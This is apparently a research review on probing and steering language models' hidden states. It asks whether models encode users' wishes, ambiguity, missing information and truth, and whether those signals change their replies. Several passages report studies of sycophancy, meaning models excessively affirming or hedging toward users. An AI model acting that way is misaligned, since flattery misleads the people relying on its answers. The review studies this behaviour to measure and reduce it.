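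Steering failed altogether on another pair of wishes, wanting support with a difficulty and wanting help solving it. The messages only imply which one the sender wants. Probes were right 71 to 86 percent of the time across the six models, against 57 percent for bag-of-words, so the wish is partly decodable. Kwon records a null result for steering because the learned direction gave S = 6 in Qwen2.5-3B and 11 in Phi-3.5-mini, while the strongest random directions reached 19 and 16.

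Steering did work when senders said openly that they only wanted to be heard, raising the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B withheld advice from 70 to 98 percent. However, a bag-of-words classifier scored 79 percent on these messages, so their vocabulary alone often reveals what the sender wants.

Failed steering doesn't show that a wish is absent from the hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a probe that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. It also reports seven attempts to improve the answers by steering with that signal, none of which had a consistent effect. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), researchers tried to make models acknowledge hints they had received. Across four kinds of hint, how well a probe could predict the acknowledgment was unrelated to how well steering could produce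 it.

The experiments support the claim that a probe can detect from a model's activations whether the sender wants recognition or evaluation. They give weaker support to the claim that changing this representation changes the model's output. They do not show that the model uses the information the probe detects when it is not being steered.

These results all come from one independent researcher, and the largest model steered has 14 billion parameters. The senders in the tests want either praise or criticism, while real senders may want some of both. Studying messages that fit either wish equally well would require a different kind of test, as would checking whether a probe works on paraphrases from outside its template family.

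### When the model's assumption is wrong

In a larger study, *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to score from 0 to 1 how far a user was seeking validation, emotional support, information and so on. They then trained probes on the hidden states of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to predict those scores. The probes learned from the models' stated judgments, not from labels researchers had assigned to the messages.

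In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes ranked a prompt with a high score above one with a low score 81 to 85 percent of the time. The stated scores matched human annotators less well, at about 72 percent on a similar measure for the best models. A probe trained this way can reproduce a model's statements about a user, including the mistaken ones.

Cheng and colleagues steered with these probes and measured sycophancy (here, excessive affirmation of the user). Pushing towards "seeking validation" and similar assumptions made replies more affirming, and pushing towards "seeking information" made them less so. Pushing towards "seeking objectivity" had the opposite effect to the one they predicted, making replies vaguer and more hedged, which they count as a form of sycophancy. Perhaps this direction encodes a neutral style, which would make replies less opinionated and so less direct.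 They state that their results don't establish a unique internal assumption, because the directions may capture language that accompanies it.

Cheng and colleagues showed people messages that implicitly seek reassurance. When the message was addressed to another person, 94 percent thought the sender mainly wanted emotional support or reassurance. When people imagined putting the same question to an AI system, only 58 percent expected that kind of reply. The models' scores for validation-seeking stayed high, averaging over 0.72. Their replies seem to follow the assumption that the user wants reassurance, which is often wrong. In Kwon's experiments, by contrast, the models encode the user's wish correctly but often ignore it in their replies.

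Although expecting information from a machine isn't quite the same as wanting it, the result casts some doubt on labels based on messages alone, including those in Kwon's tests of unstated wishes. The same words can express different wishes depending on who is meant to answer.

### Preferences a model remembers but ignores

A wish can also come from an earlier conversation. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. For each preference, they asked the system directly whether it remembered and, in a separate test, made a request where the preference should affect the reply. In one example, a user asks for help with an email that mentions a peanut allergy and later asks for a Thai dish.

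The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history in its prompt, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3 percent, or 54.6 percent with Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations and retrieves them when they seem relevant. Systems were especially bad at acting on preferences about health and emotional difficulties, although they recalled the emotional ones better than any other kind.

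Most of these failures have a different cause from the birdhouse result, though they resemble it on a larger scale. Feng and colleagues took the 722 cases in which the system with Mem0 recalled a preference but did not apply it, and gave the model progressively more help. Supplying the original conversation fixed 30.7 percent of them. Stating the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", fixed another 53.0 percent. The remaining 16.2 percent, or about 117 cases, failed even then.

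Those 117 are the only cases that clearly involve a model that has the preference in its input and doesn't act on it. A system that finds a fact when asked about allergies may not search for it when asked about picnics, so in many of the other cases the preference may never have reached the hidden states that produced the reply, and nobody trained a probe to check whether it did.

The true share could be higher than 16.2 percent, because stating one preference on its own hints that it matters. It could also be lower, because a reply passes only if it reflects the preference in a way that a reply without memory doesn't. If both replies suggest an indoor picnic, the system fails even though the allergic user gets a suitable answer.

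Restating the wish helped in both studies. In one, it repaired 84 percent of these failures. In the other, an explicit instruction to Qwen2.5-3B closed 28 of the 35 points between the default replies and perfect ones. Evidently, even when a wish can be decoded from a model, or the model can state it when asked, the wish can still have too little influence on the reply until someone spells it out.

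### Large proprietary models

Outside researchers cannot read the hidden states of models such as Claude or Gemini, so evidence about those states must come from the models' developers. A search of developers' published research, which did not cover system cards or OpenAI's work, found no study that compares what a model encodes about a user's wishes with what it says in its replies. Google's probes for Gemini, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), are meant to detect misuse.

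Two studies from Anthropic come closer, but both describe reactions to the user rather than what the user wants. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, measured emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before its reply, the same point at which Kwon's probe reads the wish. A message from a parent whose son had graduated top of his class activated "proud", and one about a dog's death activated "sad". Steering with these concepts also changed how sycophantic the model was. But "proud" doesn't show whether the parent wants congratulations or ideas for a party. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that reactions such as empathy and concern about safety appear in a model while it is still processing the user's message.

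The closest case concerns a user's native language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. They used these models to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model replied in Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the user's message to "champagne".

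Four other conversations, each involving a different language, showed the same pattern. The researchers found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, which probably taught the model to guess at a user's hidden native language. The model's internal judgment about the user persisted and its reply followed that judgment, but the judgment was wrong.

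The descriptions are less reliable than a probe in that they often include plainly false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes, and claims that recur over several tokens, are more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text the model had read, not for claims about what the model had inferred from it.

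## Ambiguous requests that models recognise but answer anyway

A model that can't tell what a user wants can ask instead of guessing. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested how often models ask, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of search questions that annotators have sorted by whether they have more than one reading. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses had the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The sample had 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones.

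Ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families answered each question. Under a separate prompt, they also judged whether the question was ambiguous. GPT-5-nano then checked the answers for clarifying questions. The table gives percentages for six of the models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
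|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Mean of ten models | 61.9 | 49.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The models called 62 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on about 1 percent of them. The second column shows that much of this apparent recognition comes from calling questions ambiguous whether or not they are. The average of each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on unambiguous ones is between 51 and 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the annotators' labels, since a careful reader can find a second meaning in many questions.

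In another condition, Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The models answered more accurately, but on average they asked for clarification on only 0.4 percent of ambiguous questions, down from 1.2 percent. Six of the ten models also recognised ambiguity less often, with GPT-4o's rate falling from 80 to 62 percent. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question can be answered, although a passage about one film doesn't show which film the user meant.

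The low rates of asking depend partly on how the researchers set up the test. They asked the models to answer the question directly, which discourages clarifying questions. They also counted a reply such as "Assuming you mean the 1982 film" as a plain answer, although it tells the user about the ambiguity. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies research agents, puts such replies in a separate category, between asking and showing no recognition.

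*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that whether a model should ask for clarification also depends on which answers it can produce. If a question has three valid answers and the model can produce only one of them, it has nothing to choose between. This explains why a model might not ask, but it is less convincing as a standard for good behaviour, because a user who wanted one of the other two answers still gets the wrong one.

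Su and Cardie think models answer requests they recognise as ambiguous because training rewards answers people rate as helpful, but they did not test this. They compared two outputs, a model's stated judgment and its reply, which cannot show whether the model registered the ambiguity while answering. That would require examining its hidden states.

### Ambiguity in one to three neurons

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for signs of ambiguity in the hidden states of three open models. They paired each ambiguous question with a more specific version, such as "Who was the president in 1989?" with the same question about Russia. They averaged the layer 14 hidden states over all the tokens of each question and trained a linear probe on 400 ambiguous and 400 specific questions.

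The researchers then ranked the neurons (the individual numbers in the hidden state) by the size of their weights in the probe. Adding noise to a handful of the top neurons ruined the probe's accuracy. One neuron mattered most in Mistral and in Gemma, and three did in Llama. They trained new probes on those neurons alone and compared them with methods that use only the model's output, such as asking it whether the question is ambiguous.

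To steer the model, they found the direction in its hidden states that separates ambiguous questions it had declined to answer from clear ones. They then shifted the hidden states along this direction on 500 ambiguous questions that the model had answered directly, changing either the selected neurons or the whole hidden state. The table gives percentages for AmbigQA.

| Model | Neurons | Best output-based method | Probe on those neurons | Probe on all neurons | Declined after steering those neurons | Declined after steering all neurons |
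|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 59.5 | 90.3 | 93.3 | 18.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 60.3 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 52.0 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 55.8 | 92.0 | 95.3 | 13.2 | 53.6 |

The same neurons stood out on a second dataset, where the small probes were right 92 to 97 percent of the time. Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 17 to 56 percent of the questions they had declined.

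These accuracies are high for a single number, and question length might explain them. The clear version of a question is usually longer because it adds a place, a date or a name, and the researchers report no control for length. Averaging over tokens can turn an otherwise uninformative neuron into a measure of length. For example, if a neuron's activation is always 300 at the first token and close to 0 everywhere else, its average is about 30 for a 10-token question and about 20 for a 15-token one, so a probe could separate short questions from long ones perfectly.

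In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found neurons like this, a few positions in the hidden state whose values are thousands of times larger than the median and barely change with the input. In Mixtral-8x7B, which has the same developer as Mistral 7B, these are positions 2070 and 3398. The single ambiguity neuron in Mistral 7B is also at position 2070. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) report in *House of Cards* that a marker at the start of the text always produces such values in Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B.

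None of these papers makes the connection, and the match does not prove it. In Mixtral the huge values also appear at punctuation and at words like "and", so the average would depend on more than length. But the explanation also fits the depth at which the signal appears. The accuracy of the ambiguity probes levels off before layer 5, and the huge values in Llama-3-8B arise at layer 2. A test on questions matched for length would show whether the explanation is correct.

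The steering results don't rule this explanation out. Sun and colleagues found that setting four of these values to zero made a Llama 2 model useless, so changing one could affect replies for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Some of the steered replies also weren't about ambiguity. When asked who the prime minister of Iraq is, the steered Gemma model replied that it had no access to real-time information. This counted as a success, although the reply didn't ask what the user meant.

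### Kinds of ambiguity in financial questions

In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states also show what kind of ambiguity a question contains. Their benchmark has 173 questions about company filings, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese. One, about Meta's operating income, is ambiguous about the entity, because the 2023 figure was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its group of apps. Others are ambiguous about the metric, such as whether income growth should be calculated under standard accounting rules or from the company's own adjusted figures.

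Probes on two open Qwen models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, correctly distinguished these two kinds of ambiguity in 80 percent of 157 questions. Always choosing the more common kind would be right 60 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a bag-of-words control and a test on companies absent from the probe's training data.

The same caution applies to their most striking result. Some questions leave open how the company recognises revenue, for example whether to count only sales completed at a single point in time. No model asked about this, yet it was the easiest kind of ambiguity for the probe to decode, with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. But the benchmark has only nine of these questions, nearly all about revenue, and the researchers had to generate more to train the probe. The two finance-literate people who took the test never asked about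 it either.

The models did ask about other kinds of ambiguity when the test allowed it. The table's first column shows how often each model asked at least one question. The other columns show the percentage of answers that matched the intended meaning when the model could only search, when it could also ask a simulated user, and when the researchers supplied the meaning.

| Model | Asked | Search only | Search and questions | Meaning supplied |
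|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 99.4 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36 | 35.8 | 28.9 | 91.9 |

GPT-4o asked the user questions in nearly every case and still did worse than when it could only search. In 87 percent of its failures, it ended by requesting details such as the exact period after the user had already replied. The model failed to use the user's answers, rather than failing to mention an ambiguity it had recognised.

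A high rate of asking on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model recognises ambiguity, because every question is ambiguous and a model that always asks is never wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o questions from AmbigQA and allowed it to ask for clarification, it did so 2.5 percent of the time. Whether a model asks evidently depends heavily on how the task presents the option.

### Probes for missing information

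*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence that models encode whether a request is incomplete. The study used six datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions, two for each of three reasons a question can't be answered: a maths problem omits a quantity, a passage lacks the fact the question asks for, or nobody knows the answer, as with whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

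The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average score ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across models.

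Vocabulary doesn't explain the results for maths and passages, where a classifier based on word counts scored 0.44 to 0.72 lower. The classifier did no better than chance on one maths dataset and one passage dataset, which consist of nearly identical pairs. By contrast, most of the questions that nobody can answer are easy to spot from their words, and word counts alone scored 0.94 on both datasets of these questions.

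Probes also worked on datasets they weren't trained on when the information was missing for the same reason. Probes trained on either maths dataset scored 0.77 to 0.97 on the other, and probes trained on either passage dataset scored 0.77 to 0.90 on the other. Scores between maths and one of the passage datasets ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and the layer.

Probes trained on one of the sets of unknowable questions scored near chance on one maths dataset, at 0.46 to 0.57. When the researchers removed from the hidden states whatever word counts could predict, the score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. The researchers leave open whether models encode the two kinds of unanswerability separately, as the near-chance scores seemed to suggest.

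### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often reveal what they want over several messages. To study this, Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user gives one detail of a task at a time. The tasks were maths problems, short Python functions and sentences written from data. A request counts as incomplete until the user has given every necessary detail. In about a fifth of the conversations, the request is complete before the last message, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which message is last.

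The probes trained on single questions failed here. In three of the four models tested, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and later layers, where they had worked well before. A score of 0.20 is worse than chance, because the probe usually rates complete requests as less complete than incomplete ones. The probes scored 0.77 to 0.85 in the first one or two layers, but part of that signal comes from surface features. In 74 to 98 percent of conversations, a probe's output switched to "complete" one to two turns too early.

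One possible reason is that the two kinds of incomplete request look very different. A maths problem with a missing quantity still reads like a finished question, but the first message of one conversation is just "I made 6 trays of them." The model's own replies also affect the score, since leaving them out of the text raised it from 0.789 to 0.829 in one model.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but so did a rule that used only a message's position in the conversation. In a fairer test, which compared messages at the same turn, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a classifier based on the words of the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states contain the information, but the probe results are no evidence that the model has inferred more than can be learned from those words.

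This is evidence against models having a consistent internal signal that a request is incomplete. The user needs the missing detail just as much whether the request comes in one message or four, but a probe that detects the gap in one case can give reversed predictions in the other.

### A gate that makes the model ask

Even a signal no better than word counts might help determine when a model should ask for clarification, so Kamiński and colleagues built a gate from the probes trained on conversations. After each message, the gate converts the probe's score into a probability that information is missing. If the probability is at least 0.5, the gate adds an instruction to ask one clarifying question. A simulated user then replies with one of the details not yet given, if any of them answers the question.

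One user wanted to know how much money she would raise from 6 trays of 12 muffins at $2 each, after donating a quarter of them. Her first message gave only the number of trays. The probability that her request was ambiguous was 0.995, and the model asked how many muffins each tray held. After her reply the probability was 0.793, and the model asked the price. Once she gave the price, the probability fell to 0.345 and the model answered $144, although she hadn't yet mentioned the donation. When she did, the model corrected its answer to $108, but the probability rose to 0.403. No threshold could have classified both of the last two messages correctly, because the complete request scored higher than the incomplete one.

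The next table shows how often each model had solved the task by the end of the conversation, in percent.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
| Recap of the user's messages before answering | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Gate using the probe | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
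| Gate using the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Gate firing at random, equally often | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Gate firing until no details remain | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

The probe's gate performs within 8 points of one that is given the exact moment each request becomes complete. It misses 10 to 32 percent of incomplete requests, but a miss usually does little harm, because the model revises its answer when the remaining details arrive, as it did with the muffins. Timing still matters, because asking questions at random did a great deal of harm.

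Compared with plain generation, the gate clearly helped Granite and Gemma, hurt Qwen and made no reliable difference to Ministral. A better probe would not change this much, because even with the true labels, Qwen scored lower than it did without the gate. Most of the remaining problem comes from how the model uses the exchange. Between 62 and 77 percent of gated conversations included at least one question from the model that none of the missing details could answer. Restating everything the user had said, which requires no probe, beat the probe's gate in all four models, though only narrowly in Ministral.

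The test may understate the value of asking. The simulated user eventually supplies every detail whether or not the model asks, so a question mostly changes the order of the details. A real user might never think to mention the donation. But real users misunderstand questions and get tired of them.

The researchers also tested a gate that made the model decline a single question if the probe fired. It beat plain generation by 15 to 21 points but did 5 to 9 points worse than a one-line instruction to decline unanswerable questions. They had trained each probe on other kinds of question, and its threshold did not carry over. In the two models examined, the gate fired on 94 to 99 percent of the maths problems and on none of the questions from one passage dataset. Within a dataset, the probe still ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight cases. Jang and colleagues similarly found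 that the cut-off moved in the labels models gave to users' preferences, although the order held.

### Knowing what the user meant

A perfect gate would detect that a request is incomplete, but it would not identify which reading the user meant. Wang and colleagues measure the missing information as log₂ k bits, where k is the number of plausible readings. The question about Meta has three readings, so choosing one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The benchmark average is 2.2 bits, equivalent to between four and five equally likely readings.

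The praise-or-criticism probe had an easier task because the sender's message contained the wish or at least a hint of it. If a request contains no evidence for one reading over another, the hidden states can at best encode what people usually mean, not what this user meant. GPT-4o's answers to the financial questions show that relying on the usual meaning can miss the user's intent. When the model could only search, 37 percent of its answers matched the reading a non-expert would assume, and 12.1 percent matched the one the user intended.

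A request often contains evidence of what the user left out. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether models can use this evidence. They gave models planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, in which a user has four or five goals on average but has told a robot about only two. The models also saw the plan the user expected the robot to follow. For example, if the plan includes calibrating a camera for a particular target, the user probably wants a picture of that target.

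The researchers first asked each model to name all the user's goals. In a second experiment, each model wrote questions for the user. Another model that knew the goals answered them, and the first model tried again with those answers. The table gives average percentages over five kinds of puzzle for the two models that completed most of them.

| Model | User's answers supplied | Unstated goals named | Lists with goals the user did not have | Lists exactly right |
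|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | No | 39 | 17 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Yes | 54 | 33 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | No | 58 | 11 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Yes | 55 | 37 | 24 |

Without the user's answers, the models named roughly half of the unstated goals, and fewer than a third of their lists were exactly right. Results varied widely between puzzles. Qwen named 75 percent of the unstated goals in puzzles about planetary rovers, while Gemma named 30 percent in puzzles about satellites.

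No model asked a question until the researchers told it to, but this is weak evidence of reluctance, since the prompt demanded a final answer in a fixed format. The effect of the user's answers is more informative. They helped Gemma find more of the goals but made Qwen slightly worse, and both models far more often added goals the user didn't have. The simulated user sometimes said false things, which may explain part of this. But it also commonly listed every goal outright, so in many of these puzzles the models only had to copy the goals down, not infer them.

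## Whether internal signals survive rewording and new contexts

Kamiński and colleagues found that probes that detected missing information in single questions failed when users gave the details over several messages. The closest tests of this kind of failure use probes for whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Their results may not apply to users' wishes, because a model has to recall a fact from its training but usually has to work out a wish from the current message. Unfamiliar wording may harm one more than the other.

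### Statements that look less like familiar text

A model that gets a reworded question wrong might know the fact and apply it badly, or its knowledge might itself depend on the wording. To find out which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements from four datasets and altered them by adding typos, inserting stray punctuation, negating them, putting them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. All of these changes keep the meaning except negation, which turns a true statement into a false one.

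They measured how unfamiliar a statement is by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ) ).

Here N is the number of tokens, and P(uᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token i given the earlier tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. For a model with public training data, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data.

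The researchers compared three readouts. Two were probes on the hidden state at the last token, one linear and the other a small neural network. The third used only the model's output. They gave the model six worked examples, asked whether the statement was correct, and divided the probability of "correct" by the combined probability of both answers. They scored each readout by its AUC, the ranking score Kamiński and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

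They then fitted a straight line to AUC against average perplexity across all versions of a dataset. A slope of 0 would mean that unfamiliar wording does not lower the AUC. The table gives the slopes for a dataset of short statements on topics such as cities and animals.

| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
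| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B, base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The hidden states have no consistent advantage. In the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, both probes lost accuracy more slowly than the output did. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the output lost accuracy much more slowly, and the non-linear probe's slope was four times as steep as the output's. Results on the other three datasets are just as mixed. Each probe lost accuracy more slowly than the output in 17 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, often by less than the margin of error.

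A flat slope can also mean that a readout was not very accurate to begin with. On exam questions about virology, the non-linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B had the flattest slope of any topic, −0.05, but its AUC started at only 0.59. The smallest Llama's output slope is probably flat for a similar reason, since Haller and colleagues also report a starting AUC of 0.59 for it. A low starting AUC can't explain the flat slope of the 70-billion-parameter model, which started at 0.98. Slopes also depend on how far the edits raise each model's perplexity, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between rows.

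The comparison favors the probes because the researchers trained a new one on each altered dataset, so a probe for statements with typos had learned from other statements with typos. Users' rewordings don't come with new labeled examples to train on. If AUC falls despite this retraining, the information has probably become harder to decode, which is a worse problem than an old probe failing to find it. Because of the retraining, the experiment also doesn't measure stability as Kunievsky and Evans define it, which would require checking whether one fixed readout gives the same result for both versions of a statement.

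Negation lowered the AUC of the output but hardly affected that of either probe, so the internal signal was steadier in this case. The fixed truth probes that had failed on negated statements may therefore have missed information that the hidden states contain.

Translation did more damage than the change in perplexity would predict, so unfamiliarity does not fully explain it. The damage also wasn't limited to facts the model didn't know. When Haller and colleagues kept only the exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the slopes steepened slightly, from −0.53 to −0.67 for the non-linear probe and from −0.59 to −0.67 for the output.

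Some of the edits are artificial, such as adding a punctuation mark after every fifth character. The researchers left out natural paraphrases because it is hard to automate rewording that keeps the meaning and is still unfamiliar to the model. But typos and other languages are ordinary in real use. If these edits affect internal signals about wishes as they affect those about facts, reading a model's hidden states would be no safer than asking the model when a user types badly or writes in French.

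### Two rewording tests with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 tested a fixed probe on reworded text and got very different results. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports that the probe's AUC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report that it stayed at 0.926. Both studies used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but they differed in what the probe had to detect and how much of the text changed.

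| | Zolfaghari | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe separates | A copy of the model trained on correct answers from a copy trained on wrong ones | Correct from wrong answers in one unaltered model |
| Part reworded | The question | The answer |
| Kind of rewording | Synonyms, new sentence structure, or translation there and back | A stock opening such as "To be precise," |
| AUC with original wording | 0.9997 or higher | 0.94 |
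| AUC after rewording | 0.52–0.59 | 0.926 |

Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five models and trained one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Training leaves a trace in a model's hidden states, so a probe can separate the copies without detecting anything about truth. To control for this, Zolfaghari trained two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes separated these almost perfectly too. The direction that separates the control copies is nearly at right angles to the one for honesty, so the two signals are mostly distinct. But removing the control direction made the honesty probe less confident, which suggests some overlap. Before this training, the best probes reached only 0.72 to 0.84.

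Zolfaghari concludes that the honesty direction depends on the phrasing of the training questions. Two other results from the same study cast doubt on this as the full explanation. The same direction scored 0.91 to 1.00 on a separate set of exam questions, whose wording differs far more from the training questions than a paraphrase does. Mild and strong rewording also lowered the AUC about equally. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.587 with synonyms, 0.593 with new sentence structure and 0.579 after translation. If wording were the cause, swapping a few synonyms should lower the AUC less than restructuring the sentence. Something else about the inputs may have changed between the original test and the paraphrase test.

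The test by Cho and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it barely changed the text. They used each original answer and four versions of it that begin with "The answer is:", "To be precise," "In other words," or "Simply put,". The words that make the answer right or wrong stayed the same, and so did the last token, whose hidden state the probe uses. They trained the probe for Qwen2-7B on original answers and tested it on all versions of answers to other questions.

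They report a loss of 7.2 percent, measured from the AUC on the training data (0.998), so the figure combines the effects of new wording and new questions. The same model's probe scored about 0.94 on new questions in their main experiment, so the stock openings account for a loss of little more than 0.01. A probe must pass this test to be useful, but passing is little evidence that it would work across the many ways a traveller might ask for a gate.

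Kwon's praise-or-criticism probe passed a harder test, with new wording in every opening, but those openings stated the wish almost outright.

### New datasets and irrelevant remarks

Moving a probe to a different kind of question is a harder test than adding an opening. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and applied them to three other datasets, the average AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. New probes trained on each of those datasets worked well in the larger models, so these models did encode the information, but in a different direction. Training on several datasets at once raised the AUC on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models trained to follow instructions, but helped the three GPT-2 models very little.

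On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, which is worse than guessing, while newly trained probes reached 0.99 in one model. Cho and colleagues interpret this as a correctness signal that points in a different direction. But new probes on the smallest GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, also reached 0.98 on HaluEval, compared with 0.73 on TruthfulQA. A surface feature such as length or style may well distinguish HaluEval's wrong answers from its right ones.

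The advantage of hidden states over the output also depended on the dataset. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen to provoke confident mistakes, a simple classifier on the hidden states scored 0.93, while the model's own probability that the answer was true scored 0.48. On the three other question sets, the two scores were within about 0.03 of each other.

Irrelevant text placed before a question can also change the judgment. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this with pairs of statements. In one pair, a description of a picture, "Four children are playing in some water", comes before the claim that the children are wet. The description supports the claim, so it should raise the probability that a truth probe assigns to the claim. Random characters, or a description of some other picture, should leave that probability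 the same as it was without any context.

Their error score compares the two effects:

error = |p(irrelevant context) − p(no context)| / |p(relevant context) − p(no context)|.

Suppose p is 0.5 without context, 0.8 after the relevant statement and 0.7 after an irrelevant one. The error is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. An error of 0 means irrelevant context has no effect, and an error of 1 means it changes p as much as the relevant statement does.

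The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, with a supervised linear probe at its most accurate layer. The output readout uses the model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect".

| Dataset | Readout | Accuracy (%) | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Model's output | 80 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| School science | Probe trained without context | 93 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
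| School science | Probe trained with context | 96 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Picture descriptions | Model's output | 69 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Picture descriptions | Probe trained without context | 84 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Picture descriptions | Probe trained with context | 94 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The probe trained without context was far more accurate than the model's output on school science, but nonsense shifted it just as easily. Training on examples that included relevant context roughly halved the errors, but an unrelated remark still had more than half the effect of a relevant one.

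The better probe has a lower ratio, but random characters probably still moved it more than they moved the output. For science claims that followed from the context, the relevant statements raised the output's average probability from 0.50 to 0.61 and the better probe's from 0.50 to 0.92. Multiplying these shifts by the error scores suggests that random characters moved the output by roughly 0.11 and the probe by roughly 0.22. These estimates are rough because the error scores average the ratios for individual claims, rather than dividing one average shift by another. The probe seems to distinguish relevant from irrelevant context better because it responds much more to the relevant kind.

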